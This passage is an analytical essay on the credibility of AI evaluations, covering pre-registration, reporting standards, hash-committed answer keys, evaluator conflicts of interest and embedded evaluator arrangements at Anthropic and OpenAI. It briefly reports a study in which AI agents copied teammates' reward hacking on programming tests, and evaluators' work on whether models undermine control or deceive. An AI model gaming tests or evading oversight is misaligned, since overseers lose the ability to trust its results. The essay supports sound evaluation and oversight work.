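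Now suppose that the model finds the error in 60 contracts on its first attempt. Given three attempts at each contract, it finds the error at least once in 78. Lawyers find 52 of the errors without reference books and 66 with them. A company that had registered nothing could announce that its model finds 78% of contract errors, compared with 52% for experienced lawyers, and both figures would be true. Under the registration, the headline result is 60% for the model and 66% for the lawyers.

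That is still a good result for the company. Its model would have come close to experienced lawyers for at most $5 a contract, and with only 100 contracts the six-point gap could easily be due to chance. The company could also publish the 78% as an extra, unplanned result. But a law firm reading the announcement would learn that a single run misses 40% of the errors.

### Pre-registration in AI research

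AI researchers rarely have to pre-register their studies. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, reports that the field's research venues don't require pre-registration and argues that they should. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that conferences and journals at least ask whether a study was registered, and that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried. PREP-Eval, a protocol for AI evaluations, divides a project into stages and emphasizes the first three. Registering those stages lets readers see whether the later analysis led the evaluators to revise their goals.

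Some researchers already register AI studies with services that other fields also use. The plan for *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent what AI can do, is on the Open Science Framework, and the paper lists where the final analysis departed from the plan.

Vaid (2026) gave more detail in the pre-registrations for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on whether agents copy each other's cheating in programming tests. Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the design, the number of agents, the main measure, the comparisons and the analysis code. The protocol also gave the range in which each result should fall. Any later amendment includes a date and a reason.

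In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat get accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The pre-registered protocols give readers less reason to suspect that Vaid picked the most alarming of many measures. Vaid also discloses that the pooled analysis of all the experiments came afterwards, and treats only the registered tests as confirmatory. But the protocols are in the project's own repository, and Vaid plans to release them with the published article. Until then, readers can't check the protocols' dates, as they could with a public registry.

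### Opening the results

A registration describes the plan for a test. To check what happened, readers need a log of every attempt, including the failures, along with the prompts, costs, code and a record of any human help. Logs can show that a model looked up an answer, that an employee steered it, or that the scoring software rejected a correct answer because of its format. First Proof's published record let outsiders make such checks.

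In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. When developers and outsiders had reported the same results, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none.

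The same study found that when more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about 52% of cases. This doesn't show whose scores were too high, and without the settings it is hard to find out why they differed.

STREAM is a reporting standard meant to fill such gaps. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* with advice from 23 experts, for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover most of the items in the model registration, but a company reports them after the test. The company should say which version of the model it tested, whether customers get the same one, how it prompted the model, how many runs it made and what happened under other conditions. For a human comparison group, it should report who the people were,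 how long they had and what they could consult. It should also state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible outside body.

STREAM grades the reporting, not the test itself. A company could earn full marks for a clear account of a poor test, though readers could then see that the test was poor.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they gave the companies a chance to dispute the grades. None of the reports included an example question, full details of how the company had drawn out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have changed its conclusion. The reports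 came out before STREAM, so they are a baseline and can't show how the companies responded to it.

One of their examples is a test of solving problems in virology experiments. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a version in which each question has one right choice. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to pick out every right choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had hidden o3's improvement. On tests of dangerous abilities, a company may prefer a low score, so a flattering format would lower the score rather than raise it, as it would in a launch post. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the format for this reason. It disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation about the format only after OpenAI's report.

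### Publishing results without leaking the questions

Openness conflicts with the need to keep test questions secret. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, but mistakes in private ones can go uncorrected for a long time, as they did in FrontierMath.

Writing fresh questions for every test and publishing them afterwards solves both problems, but it is expensive. Wohnig and colleagues propose a cheaper system in which the organiser replaces a fixed share of the questions each round and can publish the retired ones. If a quarter of a 200-question benchmark were replaced each time, the organiser would need 50 new questions per round, and each question would last four rounds. The companies' servers would already have received the older questions, but the organiser could use the new ones to check for leaks. If a model scored 80% on the old questions and 60% on new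 ones of the same difficulty, it had probably been trained on some of the old ones.

With a held-out set, outsiders also have to trust the organiser not to change the answer key after seeing the results. They no longer need that trust if the organiser uses a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint, often 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. A sound hash function makes it impractical to recover the file from its fingerprint or to find a second file with the same fingerprint. An organiser can use a hash function in five steps.

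1. It puts the questions, answers and scoring rule in a file.
2. It adds a long random number, r.
3. It computes the fingerprint h = H(r, file) and publishes h on a dated public page.
4. The AI systems take the test.
5. The organiser publishes the file and r. Anyone can then compute the fingerprint again, and if it matches h, the file hasn't changed since step 3.

The random number r prevents people from working out short answers from their fingerprints. If the file held only one answer, a whole number below a million, then without r someone could compute the fingerprint of every possible answer in seconds and see which one matched. A 128-bit random number has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, far too many to try.

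The organiser reveals all its questions in step 5. To keep most of them secret, it can instead publish a separate fingerprint for each question and its answer, and later reveal only a random sample, as Wohnig and colleagues suggest. If a dishonest organiser had changed 10 of 100 answers after the test, a random sample of 20 would include at least one changed answer about 90% of the time. The organiser mustn't control the sample, so it could select the questions using numbers from a public lottery drawn after the scores come out.

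A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the answers are right or that nobody leaked them. An organiser could also publish fingerprints of several answer keys and later reveal only the most convenient one, so the registration should say that there is only one. The organiser could also refuse to reveal the file. To prevent this, the organiser can post the whole file encrypted and give the decryption key to a third party, who releases it on an agreed date. First Proof's organisers posted encrypted answers to their first batch of problems, but kept the decryption key themselves.

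### Objections from companies and researchers

A plan that names a particular version of an AI model may be out of date before the test begins, so a registration can instead name a rule for choosing the model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) applies this idea to p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The researchers tested 14 existing models and registered their protocol on 25 March 2026. They committed to running it on the next eligible mid-tier chat model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, which turned out to be xAI's Grok 4.20. They then ran it on five later releases, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They couldn't have tuned the protocol to models they had no access to, and because new models came out so often, they didn't have to wait long.

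This method works less well when a company tests its own models, because the company can use its next model long before the public can. In that case, secret questions are the better protection. *Reproducibility* acknowledges that registration can add stress and make projects longer, though researchers generally recommend it. For a sponsored test, filling in ten rows takes much less work than recruiting 20 lawyers.

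A company cannot plan a discovery, but it can register the search for one by listing the problems, the number of attempts at each and the budget. If OpenAI had registered the roughly 4,000 problems behind its October release before running its model on them, readers could have confirmed that number and seen which problems the model failed to solve. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on registration, but registration would make claims about success rates, costs and autonomy more credible. The company could still publish unexpected results as long as it labelled them as unplanned.

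AI companies also have trade secrets to protect, but so do drug companies, and Kaplan and Irvin note that the American trial registry still requires a study's purpose, design, eligibility criteria and main measures. An AI company could register a test of "unreleased model A" and publish only the fingerprints of its prompts and harness. If a dispute arose, it could show the originals to an outside reviewer, who would check that they matched the fingerprints. The registry should open the record on a fixed date even if the company cancels the model, so that companies can't hide a bad result that way.

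Some findings are too dangerous to publish, such as prompts that get a model to explain how to make a pathogen more harmful. STREAM allows companies to leave out such details if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. A registration could likewise state that a test exists and who holds the full plan. The independent body should see everything, because a company that decides alone what is dangerous could use the exemption to hide embarrassing results, much as it could misuse a contractual right to redact.

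*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, an online proposal, considers the risk that if a registry left out hazardous research, a novice might identify that research by looking for the gaps. It replies that this objection is too broad, since it would apply to any clear map of the field. The worry is even weaker for company tests, because companies already announce that they test whether their models can help with biological weapons.

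A company could also register many tests and publicise only the best result. Registration can't prevent this, but it shows readers how many tests the company registered. If each test had a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, luck alone would produce an average of one success in every 20 tests. For this to work, the registry has to group tests by company, flag overdue results and keep every entry permanently. Contest organisers could help enforce the deadlines by turning away companies with overdue results.

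Someone would still have to compare the reports with the plans, and Goldacre and colleagues found that journals can't be relied on to do it. Goldacre's team took between one and seven hours to check each trial. Even at seven hours each, checking 200 AI tests a year would take 1,400 hours, less than one full-time job.

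## Who pays the evaluator, and who controls what is published

The people who run the tests and those who do that checking need to be paid. AI companies supply much of the money and nearly all of the access to unreleased models. Even evaluators who don't want to flatter a company have to consider whether it will hire them again next year.

### Pressure without threats

If a company renews its evaluator's contract each year with a constant probability r, the evaluator can expect r/(1 − r) more contracts, which is nine when r is 90%. If a harsh report lowers r to 80%, the figure drops to four. A modest loss of goodwill therefore reduces the evaluator's expected future work by five years, even if the company makes no threats.

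A company can also end up with lenient evaluators without changing anybody's mind. Suppose half of evaluators are naturally strict and half naturally lenient, and companies renew 90% of the lenient ones' contracts each year but only 60% of the strict ones'. After five renewals, 59% of the lenient evaluators still have their clients, compared with 8% of the strict ones. Lenient evaluators then hold about 88% of the surviving contracts, even though they all reported exactly what they believed.

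Evaluators that refuse fees still need AI companies to give them access to their models, and only a handful of companies build the strongest ones. An accountant who loses a client can look for another, but an evaluator that two or three AI companies stop inviting has little left to evaluate, and its donors may question whether to keep funding it.

AI companies pay much more than most nonprofits, so an evaluator may hope to be hired by the company they are examining. This conflict of interest remains even if the evaluator's employer accepts no money from that company.

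Control over publication can affect a report before anyone cuts anything from it. An evaluator who expects a passage to be cut may not gather the evidence for it, or may soften a finding to avoid weeks of argument, and readers of the final report can't tell that either has happened.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the strongest experiment on a remedy for conflicts of interest, which took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

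The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories for two years. They randomly chose about half the factories to stay under the old system and changed four things for the rest. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, paid the auditors from a central pool at a flat fee high enough to cover proper measurements, and sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

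Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent readings showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest drop that came mostly from the worst polluters. Factories had more reason to clean up once the regulator could see what they emitted.

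Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. The reform worked without replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones, so the problem lay mainly in the incentives.

But the researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The repeat readings may have contributed a lot. If an auditor invents ten readings and engineers have a 20% chance of repeating each one, there is an 89% chance that they will repeat at least one.

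The result doesn't apply directly to AI. Engineers can check a reading by measuring a chimney's emissions again, while two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and a regulator that could punish them. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence than anyone has about AI evaluators, and it shows that who hires and pays an auditor can determine whether the reports are reliable.

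### Anthropic hires Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar pledge.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation, so the figure is not a fee paid to Accenture.

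Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, and said it was paying because neither existed yet.

Accenture's larger conflict of interest would remain even if someone else paid. It helps other businesses adopt Claude, so a damaging report on Claude could hurt its own sales. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. When announcing an earlier commercial deal, Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude and that the two companies would form a business group around it.

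A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out criteria for evaluators, including that they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients, so it may well meet that test, but a firm can have a large stake in a product without depending on it. Accenture knows how businesses use these models in practice, which should help it find faults that a research laboratory would miss, and vouching for an unsafe model would damage its reputation. But reputation is not a complete safeguard. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts even though it had a great deal to lose.

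### The negotiations over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". In private, Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

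Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises both companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, usually removed only secret details, and let evaluators say when it had made large cuts. Reuters' sources said both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and one source thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

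The sources were anonymous, and negotiators often start by asking for more than they expect to get. But Anthropic confirmed the most important term, a right to approve a new evaluator's reports. That right is editorial control, and new evaluators are the least able to refuse it.

The worry about secrets is reasonable too. One of Reuters' sources pointed out that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks can overlap with what a company regards as valuable intellectual property. For example, knowing how much computing went into a new model helps an evaluator estimate how fast its abilities will grow, but a competitor would also want that number.

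### METR inside Anthropic

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the findings.

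METR's first large report under this relationship appeared on 5 November. METR staff had worked at Anthropic since August, equivalent to about two and a half people full-time, and had held around 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

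Readers could check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions relied on it, and it printed a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

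Labelling redactions is much better than hiding them, because readers then know there is evidence they haven't seen. They can't safely assume that this evidence was bad for Anthropic, since the company also had an obvious commercial reason to withhold favourable evidence. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so the public has to trust METR's judgement on the points where experts might have disagreed with it.

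The access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it conveyed more confidence than the private version did.

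METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

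Anthropic widened METR's access after the May criticism, so in this case a harsh report did not end the relationship. That is reassuring, but Anthropic had publicly promised embedded evaluation and was preparing to sell shares, so dropping its best-known critic would have looked terrible. A company under less scrutiny might behave differently.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, that it has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit.

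The ties are real, but it is hard to read METR's reports as biased by them. The objection that METR lacks authority is more serious. A bank cannot dismiss its examiner, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it is willing to accept the bad publicity. METR can publish the problems it finds, within the limits on confidential information, but it cannot make Anthropic fix them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

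On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research, for example, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the organisation's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work is an essential part of the deal.

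Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published detailed terms for a pilot in which its staff will spend six weeks examining the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI will cover computing, equipment and workspace but pay no fee. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

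Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can see it in advance and ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce may say if the redactions affected its conclusions. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about such models. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation receives the full report, so it would learn of a serious fault that Transluce found in an internal model, even though the public would not. This is a useful safeguard against executives burying bad news, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own structure.

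The access is also narrower than Altman promised. Transluce says it is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the original offer. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises OpenAI for its choice of evaluators and for acting voluntarily, but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

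| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects | Access | Who can redact or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays for evaluations; both companies invest in capacity | Anthropic | Planned to be comparable to an employee's | Anthropic says it reviews and approves reports by new evaluators |
| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies free model use | Anthropic invites METR | Employee-like | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto; METR can disclose them |
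| Four assessors at OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing and workspace | OpenAI; it also approves Transluce's staff | An agreed scope for each, lasting six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays; Transluce cannot publish on internal-only models |

Refusing a fee removes only part of the company's influence, because in every row of the table the company being tested still chooses its evaluator and has some say over what is published. Under Gujarat's reform, factories no longer chose or paid their auditors.

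### A standard for independence, and its critic

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. The company that supplies the system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any shares that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator. The standard includes a checklist item on whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the tested company or a direct competitor.

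In an open letter about embedded evaluators, the forum has since called on the leading AI companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's own members qualify. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces their funding and staffing ties to AI companies and to charities whose donors invest in those companies. People involved in the forum responded by pointing to the AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman then raised five objections to it in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

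**Jobs before and after the evaluation.** The checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so it misses someone who left the company last month, recently consulted for it or has an offer from it. Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period, such as 48 months at *PNAS*. In Bak-Coleman's best example, the checklist answer was correctly "No" even though a METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment.

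METR had disclosed those discussions elsewhere in the same report. That shows the value of METR's own policy, which is to consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment less after learning the full details. The checklist is still inadequate, because a less careful organisation could have given the same answer without disclosing the discussions anywhere. Adding one question to the checklist would fix this. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors already cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

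AEF-1 bars the tested company from controlling its evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, which received investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow the evaluation.

An investment does not necessarily bring control, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show any control. OpenAI also agreed to the arrangement, but only on its own behalf, and an evaluator could mislead readers by being too harsh or too kind. American heart associations have a sensible compromise for their medical guidelines. They let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

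**Family, friends and colleagues.** Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and sets up an organisation that evaluates the company. AEF-1 has a general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts, which would cover the sister's shares, but no specific question on its checklist would reveal them. People tend to answer only the questions on a form, and one about close relatives would be easy to add. Friendships are harder to deal with, because the field is so small that a rule against knowing anyone at the company would exclude most of the people who understand its models.

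AEF-1 has no safeguard against the influence of an evaluator's wish for future access. Transluce's pilot is an example. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will probably write its first report while negotiating the terms of its second. There is no sign that this will affect the report. Still, Bak-Coleman is right about the gap, and disclosure can't close it, because every evaluator could truthfully disclose the same wish. Guaranteed access for a fixed term of several years would help, as long as the company could not cut it short after a bad result.

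**Donors with shares in AI companies.** An evaluator can refuse all company money and still be funded by grants from people whose wealth depends on those companies. AEF-1 does not require it to find out or disclose what its donors own. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former AI company employees have sold theirs. Those steps would reduce the personal gain, but Bak-Coleman's complaint is about the whole network and whether the public could reasonably trust it.

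Bak-Coleman doesn't give an example of an evaluation that such a tie distorted, which weakens the complaint but not the case for disclosure. The likely direction of any bias is also unclear, because a donor who owns AI shares may prefer reassuring reports, while a donor who fears AI may prefer alarming ones. Some donors probably own AI shares and fear AI.

### ARC Prize's rules for its sponsors

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, accepts money from companies whose models it scores. It tries to limit sponsors' influence by giving them no early access to test data, having people with a conflict of interest step aside from the affected decision, and using a panel of academics as an outside check.

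The rule on early data would have prevented the central problem with FrontierMath, whose contract let OpenAI see most of the questions. A sponsor that wants an honest score loses very little by accepting the rule, so an objection would suggest that the company has another aim. The rule can't prevent leaks through a company's servers, so ARC Prize keeps a separate, fully private set for systems that it can run offline.

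Recusal works for individual conflicts of interest, such as when a staff member's spouse works at OpenAI. It works less well for money that supports the whole organisation, because all staff benefit and they can't all recuse themselves. In that case, an academic panel helps if its members can see the raw results and publish a disagreement, but much less if the organisation appoints them, decides what they see and can replace them quietly.

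None of these rules stops a disappointed sponsor from ending its support. First Proof has the same weakness, even though its donors had no say in the grading. ARC Prize can reduce the risk by spreading its funding over many sponsors. Losing a company that supplied half of its budget could close the programme, but losing one of ten companies that each supplied 5% would cause only minor difficulty.

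### Other ways to pay

Other industries have long used pooled funding, which Anthropic prefers. National banks in the United States fund most of the budget of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines them, and nuclear operators fund most of the budget of the regulator whose inspectors work at their plants. In both cases the law sets the fees, and a company that dislikes a report can't withhold them. Company money is therefore much less dangerous when the company can't choose the recipient or stop paying.

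Companies can still influence who evaluates them if a levy lets them choose between pools of evaluators. American lenders could once change regulators by changing their type of licence, and in 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for being gentler. The office was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, so it had a reason to attract them. Congress later abolished it. An AI levy would need a single pool, or at least a rule that companies can't pick the pool with the friendliest evaluators.

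A pool would not need to be enormous. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year. METR's autumn assessment took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Even at $500,000 a year per person, the staff time would have cost about $265,000, and $200 million would pay for more than 700 assessments of that size. Larger studies cost far more, and computing is expensive, but the shortage of qualified people would probably limit the work long before the money ran out.

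A voluntary pool would be easier to set up than a legal levy, but a company could leave after a bad report, so a weaker form of the renewal problem would remain. The companies could reduce that risk by paying for several years in advance. They would also have to agree on how to divide the cost. A charge based on how much each company spends on computing would fall mainly on those that build the strongest models, but they would have to report that spending honestly.

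If companies choose their own evaluators, they can gradually come to favour lenient ones, even when pooled money pays for the tests. Random assignment addresses this problem, but it requires several evaluators that could do the same job. Goodfire and Apollo Research have different specialities, so choosing between them at random for a test of whether a model schemes would make little sense. Conflicts of interest would further reduce the number of eligible evaluators, since Goodfire might have to sit out any evaluation of Anthropic.

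Random re-checks look more practical. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests on the same version of the model, without knowing the original results. The companies would have to keep that version available and give both evaluators the same access. Re-checks would expose an evaluator that had skipped tests or consistently graded a client too leniently, though they wouldn't settle every disagreement about judgement.

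Philanthropy can move faster than any of this, and it lets groups such as METR refuse company fees now. Its weakness, apart from donors' shareholdings, is that the same few donors may support most of the evaluators in a field. They decide which organisations exist and which risks those organisations study, so they have influence even if they never interfere in a report. Evaluators could at least name their largest donors and publish the share of their budget each provides, along with any AI holdings those donors are willing to disclose.

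Public bodies do not have to please a client or a donor. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, and its staff can study results that a company would never allow a private evaluator to publish. But a government that wants AI companies to build offices and data centres in its country may not welcome a report that embarrasses them, and ministers can change an institute's priorities or budget. Public salaries also make it hard to keep experts whom AI companies want to hire.

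One weakness the British institute shares with METR is that its access to unreleased models has depended largely on companies' consent. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence more than a larger budget would. Parliament could give the institute that right, pay for the work with a levy and let it assign private evaluators at random. This would be close to the system the researchers tried in Gujarat.
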